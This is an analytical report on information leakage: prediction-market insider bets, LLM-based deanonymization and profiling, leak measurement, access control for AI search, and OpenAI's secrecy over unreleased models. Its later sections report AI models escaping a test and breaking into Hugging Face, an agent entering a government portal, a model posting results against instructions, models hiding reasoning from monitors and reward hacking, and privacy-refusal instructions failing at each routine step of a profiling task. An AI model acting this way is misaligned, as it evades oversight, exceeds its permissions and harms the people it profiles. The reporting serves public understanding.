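Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, then tried to compute the score for 12,708 markets and succeeded for only 88. Only 12 of those scores were reasonably stable when he shifted the assumed time of the news. Of 32 markets in his list of documented insider cases, he could score only one, which concerned a Bitcoin fund. He could not score any of the 12 Venezuelan contracts on the list, because words such as "custody" did not identify a precise event. The score therefore cannot yet be used to measure how much leaked before the Maduro raid.

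### Whether the bets could warn an enemy

An insider's trade can be useless to an adversary. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), the best test so far, used all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket up to September 2026. It identified 208 unscheduled geopolitical events and the first public report of each. One day before that report, the main contract stood at 50 cents or more for only 56% of the events that already had a contract trading. The figure was 100% for 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were known in advance. Prices were less accurate for military strikes than for most other events, with a median of 32 cents.

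Market prices were a misleading guide to the strike on Iran of 28 February 2026. In mid-January, the contract for a strike by 31 January reached 78 cents, but no strike came. On 27 February, the contract for a strike by the next day had fallen to 7 cents. An Iranian officer who relied on these prices would have expected an attack six weeks too early and thought one unlikely the day before it happened. In the hours before the strike, six new wallets bought contracts that earned their owners about $1.2 million. If the owners knew the date, their knowledge had barely affected the price a day earlier.

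Prices were more informative when Fan and colleagues combined contracts with different deadlines on the same question. Of the days they examined, 3.9% were followed by an event within a week. When they set the threshold for a warning low enough to catch half of those days, 26.5% of the warnings were correct. Such a warning multiplied the odds of an event by about nine, as much as the airspace notice did in the imaginary B-52 mission. But much of the information in the price presumably came from news that the enemy could also read.

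The researchers also tested whether the previous day's purchases by new, large or skilled wallets improved predictions based on the price alone. They did not, and including all of them made predictions for the next three days slightly worse. This is strong evidence against watching every new account, but the test would probably miss a burst of buying in the last few hours before a single strike.

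Skilled accounts may not have inside information. Those that profited from the timing of events mostly posted an offer and waited for someone to accept it, which looks more like professional trading than a rush to use a secret. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises similar findings by Joshua Della Vedova, who argues that profits come mainly from placing orders well. The more accurate traders he studied were not more profitable, because they tended to buy after the price had moved.

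The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, however, reports that when an Orca bet on American action against Iran hours before the bombing, two other traders copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. They were evidently watching closely enough to act in time, and a foreign intelligence service could do the same. An article in the US Army's intelligence bulletin has proposed using Polymarket odds to anticipate threats, so other armies have probably thought of it.

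A gambler can tolerate many more mistakes than an air force, however. If he copies suspicious bets at 10 cents, he makes money as long as more than one in ten wins. A commander who put the whole country on alert ten times for one real attack would soon exhaust his crews. He could still take small precautions, such as moving a few aircraft or having the president sleep elsewhere. If the warning has a one-in-four chance of being right, a precaution is worth taking when its expense and disruption amount to less than a quarter of the loss it would prevent.

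Van Dyke's contracts ran to 31 January, so a Venezuelan officer who guessed that an insider had bought them would have learned only that a raid was likely within about five weeks. The United States had already been threatening Maduro in public. Neither Venezuela nor Iran is known to have acted on a bet. The danger of a bet exposing an operation seems real but mostly limited to contracts that expire within a day or two, because a large purchase by a new wallet then reveals the timing as well as the plan.

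### The Pentagon pizza index

Unlike Polymarket, the Pentagon pizza index has no record of its false alarms. Its best-known version is an X account called Pentagon Pizza Report, which tracks live customer figures on Google Maps for restaurants near the Pentagon.

The account reported a surge in pizzeria activity at about 7 p.m. in Washington on 12 June 2025, roughly an hour before news broke of Israeli air strikes on Iran. This was a notable success, although the strikes were not American and the Pentagon pointed out that it has pizza inside the building. On 3 January 2026, the account reported another surge, at a late-night pizzeria just after 2 a.m., about an hour after the first explosions in Caracas. Many people counted this as a second success, but the report came too late to serve as a warning.

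Even two perfect hits would prove little without a count of the nights when pizzerias were busy and nothing happened. Suppose the account watches ten restaurants, and each is unusually busy on 5% of nights for unrelated reasons, such as a football match or a broken oven next door. If these reasons are independent, at least one restaurant will be unusually busy on about 40% of nights (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The account would then have a surge to report on about 146 nights a year, and would match two strikes in a row about 16% of the time by chance.

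Testing the index properly would not be hard. Someone could define a surge in advance, record activity at every restaurant every night for a year, and compare the nights before operations with all the others. Until then, the likelihood ratio is unknown and could easily be close to one.

### Bets on AI launches

AI companies have a similar problem, because Polymarket also offers contracts on when they will release new products. In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the employee or identify the bets.

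Unusual Whales, a financial data company, looked for other suspicious bets on events at OpenAI and found 77 positions in 60 wallets, judging them by the age of the account, its trading history and the size of the bet. The clearest example came before OpenAI released a web browser in October 2025, when 13 wallets with no previous trades bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome within 40 hours. Thirteen separate newcomers are unlikely to have all been right by chance, but the wallets might have belonged to one person, or to people who had heard the same rumour. The 77 positions as a whole are difficult to assess without knowing how many similar newcomers bet on a launch and lost.

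A warning of this kind could be more useful to a business rival than to an army. A competitor who suspects that a launch is two days away can bring forward its own announcement, and will lose little if it is wrong. It would still learn only the date from a contract on a release, and nothing about how the product works.

The companies and the government have since tightened enforcement. In February 2026 Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, banned an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast for betting on inside information. Polymarket published stricter rules against insider trading in March. In April Kalshi banned several political candidates who had bet on their own races, and the White House warned its staff not to bet on government information. In May prosecutors in New York charged a Google employee with using company secrets to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (Gokmen, 2026, *Trial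 date set for US soldier in $400K Maduro prediction market case*).

Some states want to ban prediction markets, but the CFTC has sued states to assert that it alone can regulate these markets. Its power to punish insiders depends partly on whether such contracts are swaps, which is the question in Van Dyke's case. That should be easier to establish for a contract on an AI launch than for one on a raid on Caracas, because a major product release has obvious commercial consequences.

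## Experiments on what language models infer from public records

A Polymarket price is a single number that anyone can check in a second, but most public records are text, and an observer may have to read thousands of pages to find one useful sentence. Many facts have stayed secret in practice because nobody had the time to look for them. Language models may be removing this protection because they read quickly and cheaply.

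In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had language models infer the location, income, sex and other personal attributes of real Reddit users from what they had written. In the best results, the model's first guess was right 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95% of the time. Neither removing identifying details from the text nor training the models to behave acceptably protected the users.

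*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an inference. Someone complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn" and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Melbourne is known for its hook turns, 34D is a bra size, and *Twin Peaks* first aired in 1990, so the writer is probably a woman in Melbourne aged 45 to 50. A person who knew these things could have worked it out too, but few people would make the effort for a stranger's post.

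### Naming and profiling people for a few dollars

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify anonymous writers. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. A language model removed names, links and usernames from each profile but left details such as employers and interests. The researchers then gave each profile to an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and runs web searches. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

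Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most, because someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide. Everyone in the sample also had an identity that a search could find. If that were true of only 100 out of 1,000 anonymous accounts, and the agent still named 67% of those correctly and gave a wrong name for 7.4% of all accounts, it would produce 67 right names and 74 wrong ones. The agent was less successful with interviews of scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. It named 11 of 33 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right, though they could not fully verify them.

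Chen and colleagues worked in the other direction, building an agent that profiled people from only their full name and main employer or university. The agent searched the web, picked out pages worth reading and listed the facts it found, then used gaps in the list to choose its next searches. The first test covered 30 first authors from a computer science conference who had agreed to take part. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person. Human checkers judged 93% of them correct, which leaves about seven errors in the average profile. Human experts doing the same job found about 15 facts per person and made no mistakes.

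In the second test, 30 volunteers from a wider range of occupations checked their own profiles. The agent, now using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, found about 68 details per person, and 92% were correct. For one volunteer, it combined location tags from cafés and weekend posts to work out a weekly commute between two cities and the location of the family home, neither of which appeared in any single post. But most of what the agent found about the conference authors was less private, such as their achievements and online accounts, and academics have good reasons to be easy to find.

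The Gemini agent took 21 minutes per person, compared with 18 for the experts, but it cost less than $3. If an expert earns $50 an hour, 18 minutes costs about $15. The agent was then at least five times cheaper per person and, because it found six times as many facts, about 30 times cheaper per fact. The saving makes little difference for one important target, since a foreign government would always have been willing to pay $15, but it matters much more for 10,000 engineers. Profiling them all would take a human analyst about 3,000 hours and cost about $150,000, while the agent could do it for less than $30,000. A foreign service could then look for engineers who had all stopped publishing in the same year, much as Flerov noticed the missing fission papers.

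Chen and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse tasks that invaded people's privacy. The instruction had no effect at almost every stage, apparently because each step, such as rating a search result, looked like routine work. The agent had divided the job much as the Admiralty divided its torpedo, and again no single part revealed the purpose.

### Separating leaks from guesses

A model can also get a private fact right without learning anything from the record. *Reading Is Not Leaking*, a September 2026 preprint by Al Ameen, tries to measure how often this happens. Al Ameen created 16 synthetic firms, each with a full set of private facts and 18 months of public records, and wrote 128 questions that a competitor or spy might ask about them. Asking every question about every firm gives 2,048 answers, of which he could score 1,842.

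The usual score is the share of all questions that a reader answers correctly. Al Ameen splits it into two parts:

*Acc* = *L* × *RA* + *G*.

*L* is the share of questions whose answers are stated or implied in the public record. *RA* is the reader's accuracy on those questions. *G* is the number of correct guesses on the other questions, as a share of all questions.

Suppose a firm's record supports the answers to 30 of 100 questions, so *L* is 0.3. One reader answers 24 of those 30 correctly (80%) and guesses 20 of the other 70 correctly, so its score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.44. A more careful reader that answers all 30 supported questions correctly and leaves the rest blank scores only 0.30, although it gives a much better picture of what the firm has revealed. If the firm deleted every relevant record, the first reader could still score about 0.29 by guessing correctly at the same rate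 on all 100 questions.

Al Ameen compared six readers: four language models and two versions of his own program, which extracts evidence but does not use a language model to answer. For 56 of the 128 questions (44%), no reader gave a correct answer about any firm. No reader attempted 19 of these, including who ultimately owned the firm and how many months of cash it had left. At most 56 questions were unanswerable from the records, because a better reader might find evidence that these six missed. Adding the sixth reader reduced the count from 61 to 56.

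Guessing the most common answer to each question, without reading anything, was right 479 times out of 1,842 (26%). The best language model was right only 212 times, largely because Al Ameen had told the models to leave a question open if the evidence was insufficient. When he let his own program guess as well, it was right 512 times, but 465 of those answers were guesses. Most of these guesses were "no" to questions such as whether someone was about to buy the firm. Firms rarely announce that nobody is buying them, so these correct answers reflect the base rate rather than a leak.

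The models often presented such guesses as findings. They had to quote evidence for each answer, and an audit checked whether the quotation established the answer. Among correct answers with accurate quotations, the quotation was sufficient in 35 of 54 cases for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 3 of 98 for Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. An intelligence officer who received Llama's report would see a correct conclusion and a genuine quotation, and could easily miss that the quotation had little to do with the conclusion.

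When Al Ameen added 64 articles that stated 363 of the missing facts in ordinary prose, each model gained roughly 200 to 250 correct answers. When Gemini answered correctly and quoted accurately, the quoted text now established the answer 90% of the time. This suggests that the firms had been protected mainly by not publishing the facts, and that burying a fact in a long interview no longer hides it well.

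The 44% and 26% apply only to these firms, because Al Ameen decided what their records contained. He is an independent researcher working alone, and he read the same synthetic records many times while building his program. On Apple's real public record, the program answered 10 of the 128 questions, and two of those answers were plainly wrong. The formula is more useful than the percentages because it applies to any test with an answer key.

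### Coarser statements and deletions

Al Ameen also tested ways to hide a fact that is already public. He used 188 facts that his program had recovered from articles written for the experiment. One article stated that final approval over major decisions rested with the board of directors. He changed "the board of directors" to "its senior governance", which is still true but less specific. Giving a wider range of figures or a longer period also makes a statement less specific.

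Before coarsening, the four language models recovered between 114 and 158 of the facts. Afterwards, three recovered none, and the fourth recovered one that it had previously missed. Coarsening changed 12,600 characters and required deletion for only two facts. Deleting the sentences worked just as well but changed about 21,000 characters. Adding true but irrelevant sentences did not hide anything from his program.

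This was an easy test, because each fact appeared in only one sentence. In a smaller experiment on synthetic people, Al Ameen put each of 32 facts in two separate records. Deleting one of the two left all 32 facts recoverable. Deleting both removed the evidence, but guessing the most common answer would still have got 22 right. A real organisation would also be unable to edit some of the records, because other people wrote them.

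Deleting information can also attract attention. *Say Something Else* (2026) warns that it can make a message less useful and provoke intrusive questions, although vaguer wording sometimes fails to hide the fact. The choice between deletion and vaguer wording depends on what an observer expects to see, as with the airspace notices for the B-52s. A company has to say something about who runs it, so a vague answer is safer than none. Nobody expects a company to name its caterer, so leaving that out is unlikely to attract attention.

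Coarsening a text makes it less specific without making it false. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) instructs a language model that it may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", but not to "my wife and I". *GRASP* (2026) trains a model to infer what a text still reveals and to rewrite the text to remove it. This automates part of what the Purple Dragon teams did when they looked at their own operations as an enemy would.

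Rewriting the sentences in a record does not hide what its numbers reveal. Al Ameen searched public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity and found 483 numbered addresses belonging to Palantir, an American software company that works for armed forces and intelligence agencies. A sample of the certificates showed the total rising from 38 in October 2023 to 483 in August 2026. Anyone could infer the growth of the company's installations from these numbers without a language model, much as Allied economists had drawn inferences from the numbers on German gearboxes. He also cites a report that investors had estimated sales at the Luckin Coffee chain from its consecutive order numbers. Luckin began skipping numbers, but observers detected this by counting orders over timed periods.

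### Military and government secrets

There seem to be very few public tests, if any, of whether language models can infer military or government secrets. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports conversations in which researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot how armed forces could use such models, but they did not test whether Copilot could infer secrets.

In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for public-source intelligence and related investigations. They found no standard test for comparing systems. Researchers raised concerns about invented answers in more than 20 of the studies, but only one study measured how often a complete intelligence system produced them. That study reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that nobody else could reproduce.

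Palmieri and colleagues describe two tests that show why good results on other tasks may not carry over to inference. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91%, while human experts averaged 72%. When other researchers gave models an analyst's actual work, including sorting reports and writing up what was known about an attacker, none did the harder parts well enough for working analysts. Newer models may do better, but a test of inference would still have to resemble the actual work.

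People have long been able to infer military secrets from public records. For the Yale Report of 1951, researchers used only public sources to reproduce most of a classified order of battle, the list of a force's units and how they are organised. The report, which Al Ameen cites, remained classified until 1994. The obvious next step would be to give a language model the public record up to a certain date, ask it for the same list, and have cleared officials mark the answers. The officials would also need to count how many answers a well-informed guesser would get right. Such tests may already have taken place in secret, since their results would be valuable to an adversary.

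Al Ameen cites a 2013 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget as the official policy on combining records. The memo covers data that agencies release to the public and was written long before staff could ask a chatbot to combine hundreds of documents. The American rule on classification by compilation could make the chatbot's answer secret even if every document behind it was unclassified. But somebody would have to recognise the secret in the answer, and an employee who asked an ordinary question might have no reason to look for one.

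### AI search across restricted files

In retrieval-augmented generation, an AI search tool finds relevant passages in an organisation's files and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. Such a tool could help analysts make the unexpected connections that the 9/11 Commission wanted. It could also help someone like Manning, who needed about two weeks to copy the State Department's cables. One question could draw on thousands of cables without triggering an alarm based on each user's number of downloads.

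*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping the most sensitive files in separate collections, so that a search cannot cross from one to another. These collections work like compartments, but each needs its own copy of any shared file, so duplication grows with their number. Another method reduces this duplication by labeling every passage with the people who may see it and checking the labels during the search. The weakest method retrieves everything and removes forbidden passages before the model reads them, so a single faulty filter can expose a secret.

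Fixed permission checks are more reliable than asking a model to judge who should see what. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to enforce access rules and was right 85% of the time on synthetic roles. At that rate, a tool that made 20 independent decisions for one answer would get all of them right about 4% of the time. A careful spy would avoid naming the project, and according to the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), one filter for confidential material caught only about 74% of cases when users left the name out.

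The same survey reports that permission checks built into a database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% of queries to zero in a test of 1,000 queries. That test was too small to prove much by itself, because a true leak rate of 0.2% would still produce no leaks in 1,000 queries about 14% of the time. The better reason to trust these checks is that they apply a written rule the same way each time. But the rule has to be right, and *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in AI search, warns that many organisations already let employees open every stored document. An AI tool would make it much easier for employees to find documents that should have been restricted.

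*Fusing restricted information* (Jändel, Svenson and Johansson, 2014), a study from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, examines secrets that lie only in the connection between two databases. Even perfect filtering of each database separately will not remove such a secret, so the filter has to come after the databases are combined. The usual alternative is to give the combined result the strictest classification of anything that went into it. This is safe, but it can leave junior commanders using a picture of the battlefield that their headquarters knows to be wrong.

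Confidentiality markings are also an unreliable safeguard. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten AI agents on 1,182 cases, 44 of which contained sensitive information with an explicit warning not to disclose it. Only three agents leaked less in the marked cases. Those cases may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the warnings were useless.

An agent with access to both private files and the web can also reveal secrets through its searches. Suppose it is working on a confidential plan to buy a company. It looks up the company's share price, the competition rules in its country, and the terms of the chief executive's contract. Each search is ordinary, but someone who sees all three could infer the plan. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tested six open models on tasks that mixed company documents with web research and found that they frequently leaked company information in this way. Training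 the models only to do the task better made the leaks worse.

A model trained on restricted files may reproduce what it learned for anyone who uses it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes limiting such a model to people who have access to every file in its training data. If the model were trained on ten compartments, only the few people on all ten access lists could use it. The paper also proposes that a search tool check the permissions of everyone in a conversation, so that one person's question could not bring up a document that another participant was not allowed to see.

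## Restricted access to unreleased models inside OpenAI

Companies that develop language models also limit what their employees may know about them. Some staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, use its unreleased models for research and programming. Such a model can do harm while it is still secret. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The people responsible for preventing such harm need to know about a model long before the public does.

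### Four kinds of secret

A developer can restrict who has access to an unreleased model's weights and who knows the methods behind it, what it can do, and that it exists.

The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards. Hardly anyone needs a copy to do their job, because staff and outside testers can send questions to the model on a server without receiving the weights. Restricting access to the weights therefore makes most safety work only slightly harder.

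Methods, including the training recipe and the architecture (how the model's parts fit together), are harder to protect because an engineer can explain a good idea in conversation without copying any files. A rival that understood the idea could use it in its own model.

Knowing what a model can do helps a rival less than knowing how to build it, but the rival still learns what is possible, just as the Livermore physicists knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. Governments and safety staff need this information most, since they have to prepare for what the model might do. Hiding a model's existence also keeps them from learning anything else about it, because they can't ask for tests of a model they don't know exists.

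A company can usually separate these secrets. For example, a biologist can test whether a model gives dangerous advice about viruses without learning how engineers trained it. Separating them is hardest when the secret is a method that changes how well people can supervise the model. OpenAI's worst dispute over secrecy in 2026 was about such a method.

### Tents

OpenAI divides secret projects into compartments called "tents". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a July 2025 *Financial Times* report on them. Only employees cleared for a tent had access to its project's code, data and conversations. One tent covered Strawberry, the code name for o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Only employees cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in shared parts of the office, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's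 Security Lockdown*. Colleagues outside the tent presumably noticed that some conversations stopped when they walked in.

City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI developed its most sensitive projects on isolated, offline systems. Other internal systems stayed off the internet unless someone explicitly approved a connection, a rule that The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes as a way to protect the model weights. Staff also had to scan their fingerprints to enter some laboratories.

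One person told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing". All-or-nothing access is a poor way to apply the need-to-know rule. A safety researcher who needs one test result must either learn about the whole project, which adds another person who could leak it, or go without the result. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun giving more people access to only the things they needed.

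OpenAI tightened its security faster after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Restricting staff access offers little protection against distillation, because any customer can collect answers. It makes more sense as a response to staff leaks. In late 2023 people inside OpenAI told reporters about a supposedly powerful secret model called Q\*, and by January 2024 the company was advertising for an "insider risk investigator", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. That April it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

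OpenAI has published little about how its tents work now. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher, says she asked the company to remove her access to an executive's email and still had it nearly a year later, which suggests that OpenAI did not always keep its access lists up to date.

Anthropic similarly restricts information about its methods. It tells staff to share information with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, but not to share model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak.

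### Who needs to know what a model can do

Safety staff need to know a model's capabilities and failures, and sometimes its methods. Models like o1 write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which a person or program can check for plans to cheat. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. A safety researcher not allowed to know about such a design could not object until the company had already paid to train the model.

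Directors can delay a model only if they know about it. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has disputed her account of events. Mikita Balesni, another safety researcher, says he had discussed the argument over new designs with a board member by 2026.

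OpenAI has often told outside evaluators about models before their release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said it had given early versions of o3 to American and British government institutes and to private evaluators, including METR. But evaluators who know about a model may not be free to talk about it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it could read the model's raw chain of thought and use a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. It did so under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR warned readers of this at the top of its post, but they cannot tell whether the approval process changed anything.

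Evaluators can also have too little time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, examine its records. They got two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to examine that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Even so, their report showed the public how large the incident had been.

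Governments depend heavily on voluntary arrangements for access to unreleased models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The centre later found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the released version and combined them in an attack that worked about half the time. Its staff had at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, so a shorter or less thorough inspection might have missed the danger.

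Australia had no such warning. An OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health statistics in June 2026, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company took "way too long" to tell his government, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

### The October dismissals

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company was looking for the source of a leak, which suggests the report contained at least some real information.

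A *Wall Street Journal* article, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that OpenAI's security team asked Wang, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Tomek Korbak, to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected them of giving Greenblatt details of model designs, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

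OpenAI says the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that, after the three published a letter of protest, the company said there had been a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

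The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry. He says the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post). Balesni had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed the company's secrets first. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to the executive's email. She had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

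The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular researcher is the source, and that 80% of leakers and 60% of other researchers use such messages. Learning that the researcher uses them raises the probability only to about 13%. The messages also destroy the record that could settle the question, so a company could reasonably forbid them, but it would need to tell people beforehand.

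OpenAI may have stronger evidence. It also has a good reason to be vague in public, since describing exactly what leaked could confirm the design to its competitors. It could still tell the three researchers privately and in writing what they had done, but they say it has not. The public evidence doesn't show whether they broke a rule. There is better evidence that the rules for talking to outside evaluators were unclear, because the company's own contact with METR says he still doesn't know which one he broke. The letter asked OpenAI to set out those rules.

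Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible whatever the reason for the dismissals, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong can be sure of avoiding it only by keeping quiet.

### What insiders told Axios

In November 2026, Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, many employees believed that unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

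The sources had two main worries. One was that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can teach a capable model to collect the reward by getting round a restriction instead of doing the task properly. The other was that some internal models concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that the models were difficult or at times impossible to control during some tests.

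OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, Business Today reports.

Anonymous sources choose themselves, and alarmed people have more reason to call a reporter, so the report is better evidence that serious problems exist than that most staff see them the same way. A petition asking the US government to slow AI development is more useful for judging how widespread concern is. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Wang, one of the 1,386 signers, guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading AI companies.

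Her guess implies about 14,000 to 17,000 employees, who would make 14 to 17 disclosures a year at the illustrative rate of 0.1% per person per year. Axios found more than two dozen sources for one article. Some may not have been employees, and some may have spoken with permission, but the number is consistent with a workplace where many people share a grievance and disclosures come in clusters. Compartments do little to prevent such disclosures, because someone can describe an alarming model without revealing how it works.

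### Published proofs

OpenAI itself made one capability of its unreleased models public, their skill at mathematics. One such model made headlines for it in May 2026, and by November an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems. Axios also reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

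A proof is unusually good evidence of what a secret model can do, because a mathematician can check it without access to the model. But it shows only that the model succeeded at least once, possibly with help. A model that produces 300 proofs in 400 attempts is far more reliable than one that needs 10,000, and readers can't tell which they are dealing with from the proofs alone. The proofs also reveal little about the model's methods, which are the secret the company values most, so it can publish them without giving those methods away.

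They revealed nothing about the model's behaviour either. The model that made headlines in May had also posted its own test results publicly, against OpenAI's instructions. By Transformer's estimate, OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened, and about two months after celebrating the mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour. In the meantime OpenAI had withdrawn the model, which it later returned to internal use with better safeguards. Outsiders would have been wrong to take the earlier silence as a sign of good behaviour, since companies publicise achievements much more readily than failures.

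### What the law requires

Of three state laws on advanced AI, only California's SB 53 was in force in mid-2026. It requires developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also consider whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

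Those assessments are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but companies opposed this and legislators dropped it. The law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards, and the one science adviser who reviews the reports cannot order changes. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an honest assessment might describe how to defeat a safeguard. But the state could disclose that an unreleased model exists, and what kinds of risk it poses, without revealing how to defeat its safeguards.

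SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents, but its threshold is high. Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, thinks the Hugging Face attack would probably not have met the reporting threshold in any of the three state laws. California sued OpenAI in November anyway. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

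New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly the same wording on internal use. It also lets the state's Department of Financial Services issue regulations, which could specify what companies must report. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is adequate.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, companies should assess serious risks during development as well as after release, and give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a vague term. The main report to the EU's AI Office is due when a company puts a model on the market, so a company that kept a powerful model for its own use might never have to send one.

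SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on critical safety risks. They apply when these employees report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The law does not list outside evaluators or journalists as recipients. An employee in Korbak's position would have much more legal protection if he took a warning to the attorney general than if he gave the same warning to METR.

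In 2024, former OpenAI researchers complained in an open letter that companies had "only weak obligations" to inform governments about risks and none to inform civil society, as OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024) reports. SB 53 has somewhat strengthened the duty to governments, but developers still mostly decide what the public learns about unreleased models.

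### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

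OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture |
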